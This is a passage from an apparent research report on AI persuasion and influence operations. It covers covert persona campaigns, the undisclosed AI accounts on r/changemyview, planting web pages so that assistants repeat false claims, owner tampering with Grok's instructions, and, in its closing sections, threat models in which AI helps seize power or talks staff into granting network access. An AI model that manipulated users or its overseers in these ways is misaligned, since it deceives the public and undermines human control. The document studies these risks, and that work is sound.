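Operators can also use a trusted person's name without that person's help. The Burke Institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, about migration policy, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

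These experts were far more distinguished than the invented journalists, yet the institute's posts got few views. The experts did not know about the institute, so they never mentioned it to their readers. Their reputations might have reassured someone who had already found the website, but they brought nobody to it. The invented journalists had no reputation, but they did better because editors presented their work to an audience.

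Impersonating someone may work better in private, where the operator has already found the target. In a case from Anthropic's September report that Mina describes, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the imitations to converse with people who did not know they were reading an AI-assisted impersonation. If those people trusted the activist, the operator benefited from his reputation without winning him over. But the activist could expose the impersonation as soon as one of them mentioned the conversation to him.

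OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another method, which OpenAI thought was new. Operators invented people living in the United States, including Chinese immigrants, and used them to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the country. The influencer already held these views and had an audience, so the fake fans only had to offer praise. This costs almost nothing compared with a contract worth $400,000 a month, and the influencer has no paymaster to reveal. But the operators can't be sure that the praise changes what the influencer does next.

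### Communities of invented people

A more radical forecast is that AI will manufacture the trusted people as well as their messages. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a preprint later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. Such a swarm could join a community, learn how its members talk, and make a fringe opinion look widely held.

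Suppose a town's online forum has 400 active members, and an operator adds 20 invented residents. For six months they discuss bin collections and lost dogs, and then half of them begin to complain about the rail line. A real member sees ten familiar names on the same side. If each persona posts five times a day at a cent a post, the whole effort costs about $180. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 18,000 posts, the work would take 600 hours.

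A swarm of this kind would have two of the advantages that Lazarsfeld and his co-authors saw in personal contact. The invented residents seem to have no political purpose, and they can offer companionship to people who agree with them. In a small town, though, people may eventually notice that nobody has met these neighbours.

The parts of the forecast have stronger support than the whole. Experiments show that language models can persuade strangers, and existing systems can already remember past exchanges, plan and keep up a persona. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It also distinguishes them from sets of fake personas that a human still directs. By that standard, the Iranian comment accounts were not a swarm, so their failure is weak evidence of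 how well one would work. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that the eventual impact is not settled.

Apparent consensus may not require such elaborate characters. The "reply guy" accounts that Renée DiResta describes only echo other people's posts and have no friendships to maintain. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a very simple form of echo in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). They gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one anonymous, artificial positive vote as soon as they appeared. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than those without it. Artificial negative votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The experiment does not answer the harder question of whether a crowd of fake accounts can change what people think of a rail line.

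### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing invented personas in a real community. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed identities that would lend weight to their arguments, including a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

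The researchers compared three methods. The first gave the model only the text of the post. The second added the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the author's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In a draft shared with the forum's moderators, the researchers reported that the accounts earned deltas for 17% of comments with the first method, 18% with the second and 9% with the third. Human users earned them for about 3% of comments. The researchers also wrote in the draft that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments.

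No one on the forum had agreed to take part, but the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were outraged and Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, so other scientists have had no proper chance to check the figures.

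If the figures are roughly right, accounts that nobody knew could persuade people who were not being paid to listen. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that strangers can't persuade people unless someone introduces them. The first two methods also performed almost equally well, which fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that personal information adds little.

The comparison with human users is much less informative. Many human comments on the forum are short or careless, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to people and machines. Users may also award a delta as a courtesy for one good point. The researchers did not compare the same argument with and without the false identity, so there is no way to tell whether claiming a trauma counsellor's experience helped. They could have tested that openly with volunteers.

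The forum also provided an audience, because its members ask strangers to argue with them, which few communities do. An invented resident who argued with everybody on the town forum would soon lose the goodwill earned by six months of posts about lost dogs. Forums also have gatekeepers. Reddit's systems banned some of the researchers' accounts during the experiment, and the moderators could remove the rest once they knew about them.

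### What AI has made cheaper

Whether campaigns still need human voices depends on what they use them for. AI has largely removed the need for people to write in a believable voice. *Generative Propaganda* (Morgan Wack, Linvill and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Russian-backed website DCWeekly, found that after the site began to use AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants considered them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Editors also believed the invented journalists were real people, and forum users believed the same of the Reddit accounts.

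Every exposed campaign in this report that reached a large audience did so through someone who already had one, whether a commentator, editor, reporter or politician. AI has made these people easier to find and approach, and it can supply an editor with a column that is ready to publish, but it has not given operators a comparable audience of their own. The Burke Institute's operators had AI-written posts, famous names and a dozen Telegram channels, yet a typical channel still had fewer than 20,000 followers.

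So far, the exposed campaigns are better evidence that operators recruit human intermediaries than that they bypass them, and the recruits are mostly unwitting. The campaigns don't show that the audience must trust a particular person. Readers of the Port St. Joe Star had never heard of Ervin B. Hoskins, and may have given little thought to the newspaper's judgement. They may have read his column because it was in the paper they had open. The column might have done as well at the top of their feeds, if the operator could have got a ranking system to put it there.

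## Whether AI is becoming a trusted adviser on public affairs

Operators of covert campaigns had to find an editor or commentator to reach an audience. Someone who asks an AI assistant about the news is already paying attention, so whoever shapes the answer can reach them without an intermediary. The view that AI can replace human intermediaries depends on how often people ask assistants about the news and how readily they accept the answers.

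### How often people ask, and for what

The largest count of political questions comes from Zu, who analysed 4.30 million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and other models between 2023 and 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included questions about benefit forms or court rulings. A language model did the labelling and matched human coders on 85% of a test set of 3,000 messages. Most of its mistakes were labelling non-political messages as political.

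Of about 249,000 political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the model to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued for one. In the largest of the three collections of conversations, elections and voting made up 4.8% of the political conversations, while policy and government services each made up nearly 19%.

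None of the collections is a sample of the public. The largest came from people who let researchers publish their conversations in return for access to ChatGPT, and someone with a delicate question about an immigration case might well refuse. Another came from a website where visitors compare models. The third contains conversations users chose to share through a public link, and 18.7% of those were political, compared with 3.3% in the largest collection. People seem to share political conversations more readily than requests for recipes, so how researchers obtain conversations can change the measured share of political ones more than fivefold.

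Zu also compared American conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. The share that touched on politics rose by 3.9 percentage points. Among political conversations, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points, and emotionally charged language became more common. Users outside the United States also raised politics more often, but they did not become detectably more opinionated. Many of the Americans, who had already voted by then, seem to have wanted to react to the news rather than get advice.

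Surveys are a better guide to how many people consult AI, though respondents may misremember what they do. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In October, Pew asked specifically about the midterm elections, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the results. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) covers dozens of countries and territories, though the institute asked some questions in only 27 of them.

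| Who | What they say they do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | Read AI summaries in search results | 60% |
| American adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | Use chatbots for anything | About 50% |
| American adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | Use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| American adults (Van Green) | Use chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
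| Adults in many countries (Reuters Institute) | Use chatbots for news every week | 10% |
| Adults in many countries (Reuters Institute) | Have AI as their main source of news | 1% |

A small but growing share of people use chatbots for news. Weekly use was 7% a year earlier in the Reuters Institute survey, and Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Only about one in six American chatbot users was asking about the midterms three weeks before the vote.

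NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, a conversation he might once have had with a friend or relative. He already used it to plan meals and look for work. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, then compared the candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor contests with little news coverage.

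Johnson's case is close to what the replacement view predicts, since a familiar assistant took over a conversation that used to need a person. But he also called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" that follows whichever way he leans. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people may come away more confident without having learned more. An adviser that mostly agrees with its users is unlikely to change their minds, though it could still leave out an unflattering fact about a candidate they had never heard of.

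### What kind of trust this is

Across the countries in the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%). A single survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people more trusting or trusting people are more willing to try them. Trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else.

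Many Americans who get news from AI chatbots doubt some of what they see. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of those who ever get news this way think they at least sometimes see inaccurate information. In 2025, only 24% of such users told Pew Research Center that they found it easy to tell what was true. About six in ten American adults are also not confident that American firms will develop and use AI responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and Democrats are more doubtful than Republicans.

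Many users believe an assistant is competent enough to be worth asking, but few people assume that its owner means well. This trust is weaker than what people have in a sister or a family doctor, but it may still be enough for manipulation if users don't think about the owner while reading an answer.

AI summaries in search results need even less trust to reach people, because people see them without choosing to consult an AI adviser. More Americans read these summaries than use chatbots, but the surveys provide little information on how closely people read them.

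A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This is especially common in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary, where the press is less free or people trust it less. The answers can affect which newspapers and broadcasters users believe, so a slanted answer could keep influencing them after they close the app.

Users could check what a chatbot tells them by reading the original source. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news story, which is a little under half of those users. People tend to exaggerate such good habits, and those who click see only the sources the chatbot selected.

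### Whether people stop believing an assistant that is always wrong

Consulting an adviser is harmless if people can tell good advice from bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

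In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. When the model had been right all four times, 95% of students adopted its answer to the last puzzle. When it had been wrong all four times, 61% still did. The researchers had chosen a final puzzle that each student was unsure about, and they estimated that 40% would have switched by chance. Four wrong answers in a row therefore removed much of the model's influence, but not all of it.

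The students adjusted their trust to the model's record only because they received feedback on the answers. Without feedback, people accepted the advice of an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and that of an always-right one 38% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People rarely get such feedback on political claims. A resident who reads that a rail line will pay for itself in 20 years can't check the claim until then, and even then people will disagree about the accounts.

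Students relied heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In a later experiment, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so this does not show how an AI would compare with a trusted teacher. These results weigh against the idea that an assistant must earn its influence through months of good service. They suggest that people trust a fluent adviser at first and withdraw that trust if they catch errors, which is closer to the bypass view. But a good record helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers.

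Students in the first experiment could tell fairly accurately how often the model had been wrong, but not why. Those with the always-wrong model thought its errors were about as likely to be accidental as to come from someone instructing it to mislead them. A manipulator who is caught can therefore plausibly claim that the slant was accidental.

People are easier to persuade about puzzles than about politics, because few care whether a canoe rises or sinks when someone throws out an anchor, but many have political loyalties and long-held opinions to defend. The results therefore apply best to questions on which users have no view yet, such as whom to vote for in a race for county judge.

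Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a policy question. Their 407 participants read about a flood barrier planned for a fictional city, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

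The researchers varied how friendly the assistant was and whether it explained things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. Friendliness or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive. With both, it was roughly as persuasive as the plain, neutral assistant, which remained the most persuasive. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither friendliness nor tailoring affected persuasion by raising trust.

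The chatbot showed friendliness through greetings, praise and emojis, which are a poor substitute for an old friend's warmth and may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risk. The experts also had no chance to reply, so some participants may have switched because they heard the other side last. A leaflet might have had the same effect. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. However, they did not assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

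### Settling arguments in public

On X, users can reply to a post by tagging the chatbot Grok and asking whether the post is true, and everyone in the conversation can read the answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The arrival of these bots coincided with less use of Community Notes, a system in which X's users write the corrections themselves (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*).

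People who tag Grok often aren't asking for advice. They may expect its answer to support them and want the other person, or the audience, to see it. Grok then serves as something like a referee whom both sides accept. Its answers can reach people who never consult a chatbot, and they appear during a conversation between humans.

He and colleagues tested whether people accept fact-checks from a chatbot whose politics are opposed to their own. They did so because anyone who settles disputes normally has to seem impartial, and Grok's owner has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. They gave 705 Americans political headlines to rate for trustworthiness, then had them discuss the headlines with a chatbot and rate them again. One chatbot searched only left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-wing principles. The other did the same for the right.

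Both chatbots changed people's ratings, including those of people with opposing politics. When a chatbot said a false headline was false, its politics made no difference to how far trust in the headline fell. But trust in a true headline rose less when both the headline and the chatbot confirming it came from the other side of politics.

This fits badly with the idea that people accept corrections only from their own side. It also differs from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which accusing a chatbot of party bias cut its persuasive effect by more than a quarter. Their participants had read an explicit warning that the chatbot was biased, while those in the headline study saw only a list of the outlets the chatbot would use. Renault and his co-authors found that responses to a Grok fact-check split along party lines when people knew it came from Grok, but responses to Perplexity did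 not. A chatbot that looks neutral may therefore be more useful for manipulation than one with a famous owner.

In the study by He and colleagues, chatbots also changed people's trust when they gave the wrong verdict or no clear verdict. In Renault's study, Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings to the same posts only a little over half the time, so wrong verdicts can't be rare.

### Slanted help with writing

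AI also helps write the messages people send each other. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people's views drifted towards those of a slanted writing assistant. The subject, whether social media is good for society, was fairly mild.

More recently, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others repeated the test with 2,582 people and harder subjects, including the death penalty, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's position, and most noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. Reading similar suggestions as a fixed list changed opinions less, so writing with the assistant seems to have an effect beyond the information it supplies. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others afterwards did not reduce the shift.

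That last result contrasts with the chatbot experiments by Orchinik and Rand, where a short warning halved persuasion. Perhaps readers can argue with a chatbot's case because they recognise it as somebody else's, while writers who accept a suggested phrase see it as their own and are less likely to question it.

A slanted writing assistant reaches both the writer, whose opinion may shift a little, and the readers, who get a message with the same slant under a name they know. A pastor who drafts a newsletter with such an assistant passes the slant on to the congregation without knowing it. Writing and editing made up about an eighth of the political requests that Zu counted. Nobody has yet measured how much of the slant remains after people edit an assistant's suggestions for a reader they know.

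### Advising the people whom others ask

The pastor is an opinion leader with an AI adviser, and some evidence suggests that opinion leaders are among the first to use one. In the Reuters Institute survey, 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news every week, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. Use is also higher at both political extremes. Katz similarly found in the 1950s that the people others consulted paid more attention to the media than their followers did.

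Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Records that *New Scientist* obtained the same year showed that Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, had used ChatGPT to help choose his human intermediaries by asking it which podcasts he should appear on.

Suppose a city has a million adults, and 100,000 of them are people whose friends and colleagues ask them about politics. If 18% of this group use a chatbot for news, that is 18,000 people. If each passes on what they learn to five others who don't use chatbots for news, the answers reach another 90,000. At the survey's overall rate of 10%, 100,000 adults in the city use chatbots for news directly. Word of mouth would therefore nearly double the audience, and the extra people would hear the message from someone they know.

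Intermediaries may also correct what they pass on, since they know more than average about the subject. But Yazan and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less and yet followed its advice more. Busy intermediaries may therefore not check an AI's advice, even if they know it can be wrong.

AI may also influence whom people choose to listen to. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, put 1,265 people into small online groups around the 2024 American election. Participants rated whether a political statement was true, read other people's answers, revised their rating, and then chose three of six accounts to follow. For some participants, one of the accounts was a chatbot that always gave them accurate, personally tailored information.

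People with the chatbot moved further towards the truth. The researchers stress that 70.2% followed it at least once in three rounds, but picking three of the six accounts at random each time would produce a higher figure, 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). More strikingly, about 38% of all those with a chatbot followed it in every round, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice, so many people seem to have decided early whether they wanted it.

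Participants with a chatbot also followed human accounts whose views were closer to the truth, and so closer to the chatbot's. This may be partly because everyone in their groups had a chatbot too, which could have made the humans available to follow more accurate. If the chatbot did influence whom participants followed, it could change whom people take advice from as well as what they think. A dishonest chatbot might then steer people towards humans who already repeat its claims, without anyone having to recruit them.

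### What an owner could do

The owner of an assistant can alter every answer with a few lines of text. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions behind Grok's replies on X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company never publicly named the person, but it promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor its answers around the clock.

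Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and absurdly off topic, which a competent manipulator would avoid. Two months later, users reading Grok's reasoning saw it search for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. This influence was subtler because it appeared only when someone asked about that subject, and users found it only because xAI let them see the reasoning.

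An owner would have to steer a model deliberately to have much effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed policies with language models. When the researchers told a model to argue for one side, views moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, they detected no effect, even though the models they studied take strongly partisan positions on particular topics when asked. Familiarity with language models made no difference, which is again little evidence for the replacement view, though using chatbots in general is not the same as relying on one particular assistant.

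So a model's accidental leanings seem to matter much less than an owner's decision to use it to persuade people. Arguing openly for one side is also the easiest kind of slant to notice. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a more discreet owner would have far less influence, at least when users have not raised the subject themselves.

### What outsiders could plant

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer, so people who do not control an assistant can try to influence its replies by publishing pages for it to find. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim.

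It worked because no other web page covered the subject. The best-known political attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The network produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anybody reads them, so researchers came to suspect that they were meant for AI systems. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories and found that a third of the answers repeated them.

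Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the effect in a later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, usually on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. NewsGuard had chosen stories it knew the network was pushing, and some of its questions were leading or openly asked for propaganda. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits if they worry about the problem.

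Both findings can be correct. When someone asks a chatbot about the war in Ukraine in general, it finds thousands of reports, and a planted page is easily lost among them. But if the question is about an obscure claim, the only pages it finds may be by the people who invented the claim. Planting therefore works best on topics that few people ask about. A false story about a judge in one county might reach only a few hundred voters through their assistants, but that could be enough to sway an election that nobody else has covered.

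Planting also needs no human intermediary in the usual sense. The operator doesn't have to persuade an editor, and readers see the claim in the words of an assistant they already use. However, the assistant often lists its sources, and a link to an unknown website may reveal to anyone who checks that the claim was planted.

### Whether trust survives exposure

There is limited support so far for Simon and Altay's expectation that audiences will desert a source they catch using AI to deceive them. In July 2025, two months after the South African episode, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and xAI apologised. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Renault and his co-authors collected requests up to September, which show that people on X also kept asking Grok to check facts.

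These episodes were short and clumsy, and xAI presented them as faults, which many people forgive more easily than deceit. In the puzzle experiment, students could not tell the two apart, so any owner could claim that deceit was a fault. It is also inconvenient to leave an assistant that holds years of notes, preferences and unfinished work. A person who no longer trusts it on politics may still use it for recipes, and then ask it about a ballot measure because it is already open.

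Some users may even prefer a slant. According to research that He and colleagues cite, Republicans on X tend to choose Grok for fact-checks over Perplexity, which has a more neutral reputation. Like readers of partisan newspapers, these users might see a lean towards their own side as honesty. An owner who tried to move them the other way would probably lose them quickly.

### One adviser or many

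About 700 million people a week used ChatGPT by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu quotes. No human opinion leader has had so many people asking for individual advice. In the United States, 44% of adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Google's Gemini. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude.

An assistant can seem to its users like millions of separate advisers, but its owner can control it as a single one. Two neighbours who ask about the rail line may word the question differently, have different histories with the assistant and get different answers, yet one instruction from the owner can change what both of them read.

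Whether voters rely on many advisers or on one AI assistant matters most when the advice is wrong. Suppose that any adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong about a ballot measure. If a country's voters rely on 1,000 independent advisers with equal followings, about 10% of voters will get bad advice, and the share will nearly always fall between 8% and 12%. If they all rely on one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, the expected share is still 10%, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does.

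A single adviser is also easier to monitor than 1,000 separate ones, through the regular audits that Velez and colleagues suggest. But audits will work less well as assistants learn more about their users, because no outsider can reproduce an answer that depends on years of private conversation.

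## Whether a catastrophe would need a mass audience

An AI system would have to influence millions of people to cause some of the harms that worry people most. For others, it might have to influence only one engineer who can change a setting. Four threat models show how widely the required audience varies:

| Threat model | How many people must change | How far | For how long | Are they strangers? |
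|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping a close election | Tens of thousands, out of millions who receive the message | One vote, mostly among people with weak preferences | Until polling day | Yes |
| Wearing down a society's ability to reason together | A large part of the population | A little at a time, in no particular direction | Years | No, if it happens through assistants they use every day |
| Helping a small group seize power | Dozens to thousands of officers, officials and staff | Very far, since they must break the law or stand aside | Days to months | Mostly colleagues and subordinates |
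| An AI system winning the cooperation of the people around it | One to a few dozen | Sometimes only far enough to approve a request | Minutes to months | No, they work with the system |

These are rough orders of magnitude. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure how much the average stranger's opinion of a policy or candidate changes. Those measurements are useful for judging the threat to elections but much less useful for judging the other three threats.

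### Tipping a close election

In 2016 Donald Trump won Pennsylvania by 44,292 votes, Wisconsin by 22,748 and Michigan by 10,704. Hillary Clinton would have become president if she had won all three. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Reversing the result would therefore have taken switches equal to just over half of the margin in each state, or 38,875 in total.

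people who must receive the message = switches needed ÷ share of recipients who switch

In experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, an advertisement changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. The median expert consulted by Chen and colleagues expected 14% of an advertisement's survey effect to remain in a real campaign. Together, these figures suggest that an advertisement switches about one voter in 1,000, if all of its effect comes from people changing sides. About 13.9 million people voted in the three states.

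| Share of recipients who switch | What might have that effect | People who must receive it | Compared with voters in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | An advertisement in a real campaign | 38.9 million | 280% |
| 7 in 1,000 | The same advertisement with its full survey effect | 5.6 million | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | A chatbot conversation some weeks before the vote (a guess) | 3.9 million | 28% |
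| 1 in 20 | A conversation as effective as the one about college tuition | 0.8 million | 6% |

If every voter had seen the advertisement once, about 14,000 would have switched, a little over a third of the number needed. A chatbot that had to find its own audience would have switched fewer. If 0.9% of the voters had held a real conversation with it, as in Chen and colleagues' second Meta campaign, there would have been 125,000 conversations. At a rate of one switch per 100 conversations, 1,250 votes would have changed.

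The owner of a popular assistant would have come closer. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they used chatbots for information on the midterms. The same share of the 2016 voters would be 1.1 million people, and a company that controlled every assistant they used would have had to switch 3.5% of their votes. That would be hard in a presidential race, where most people have made up their minds.

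Some margins are much smaller. The 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida, so the result would have been reversed if 269 voters had switched sides. If one in 1,000 recipients switched, a message would have had to reach 269,000 people in a state where about six million voted. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close. An operator has to spread the effort over every state that might matter while opponents try to persuade voters of the opposite, so Simon and Altay have good reason to doubt that AI will often decide elections. Voters can also reverse a result at the next election, unless the winner prevents one from being held.

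### A slow loss of shared judgement

A society could lose its ability to reason together without anyone winning a majority over to a particular belief. This might happen if everyone's AI assistant confirmed what its user already thinks, or if people stopped believing anyone outside their own group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "epistemic disruption" as a challenge separate from AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider process in which AI gradually replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice may then give people less control over all three, even if nobody plans it.

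Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is an early account of how persuasive AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Barnes begins with a reason for doubt. Our ancestors gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. In particular, people should rarely change how they act on anything important because of a short interaction with a party they don't trust. Mercier's argument about open vigilance is similar.

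But Barnes makes an exception for AI systems that people come to rely on. Persuaders have always been short of time to spend with each person. Friends and partners have that time, and they probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do. An AI companion or assistant could spend as much time with everybody. Barnes describes three systems and estimates the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

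| System | Effect on about half of the people who try it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charismatic avatar that people know may be lying | They trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | Within months it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They trust it above their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

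Barnes calls these "very made-up numbers". The descriptions are more useful, because they define success as becoming a person's preferred source of advice. A persuader who achieves that can change a mind temporarily, as long as the person comes back before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues measured fading over ten months after a single conversation, so their result is weak evidence about an adviser that people consult every day.

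Experiments since 2021 have shown that an unfamiliar chatbot can change survey answers quite a lot in a few minutes. The evolutionary argument is about important actions, and the participants risked little more than part of a £1 bonus, so these experiments don't refute it. They haven't confirmed the exception for assistants either. In the study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks with a slanted assistant barely changed people's opinions on the slanted topic, though the topic rarely came up.

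If the exception holds, Barnes expects the ideologies that spread most aggressively to benefit. They could keep their followers more reliably and pass on their beliefs more faithfully. Parents might then let their children use only AI systems that share the family's views, for fear of what a rival system would teach them. At the extreme, society would split into groups that cannot cooperate, or an authoritarian state would become very hard to remove.

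Barnes also makes several of the sceptics' points, including that earlier alarms about a decline in public reasoning have mostly been wrong and that social media probably hasn't made people more polarised. Barnes rated the danger from persuasion at about a tenth of that from AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. *Slightly super persuasion will do* extends the evolutionary argument to AI's own abilities. Because evolution trained people heavily in persuasion and hardly at all in mathematics, the argument goes, AI should surpass them at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. The writer then doubts this conclusion, partly because language models already write persuasive comments on r/changemyview. Evolution also prepared people for human liars, and a chatbot may not set off the same suspicion.

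This threat model needs a larger audience than any of the others, but the company behind a popular assistant already has one.

### Seizing power with few people

A group that seizes a government usually needs soldiers to obey it, officials to keep working and everyone else to stay at home. AI could reduce the number of people the group has to win over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A leader with a loyal AI workforce doesn't have to persuade reluctant officials, because software can do their jobs.

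*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut feeling. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving an AI company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it. A head of government already holds office and has millions of followers, so any mass persuasion may have happened years earlier, in an ordinary election.

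Persuasion could still matter among the people whose help the group needs. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch, who writes for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, counts changing what people expect others to do as persuasion. Linch's example is convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup.

Suppose a country has ten generals, and each will join a coup only if at least six of the others do. None of them will move first. But if each comes to believe that seven others have agreed, all ten will join, and the false belief will become true. The persuader doesn't have to convince anyone that the coup is a good idea. Watts and Dodds's simulated people similarly switched once enough of their contacts had. But the generals are better protected, because they can call one another and any of them can report the persuader.

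### An AI system and the people who work with it

AI systems still depend on people for many things, such as permissions, computers and physical work. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI might talk people into doing what it can't yet do itself. An engineer might give it access to another network, or a manager might ignore a warning.

Linch argues that many of the most likely early routes to AI takeover depend on superhuman manipulation. The argument assumes that AI is already within the human range at manipulation and could soon go well beyond it. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not capable of hypnosis. Linch adds that such persuasion could be catastrophic even without a takeover, for example by giving people false beliefs while they are deciding how to handle superhuman AI.

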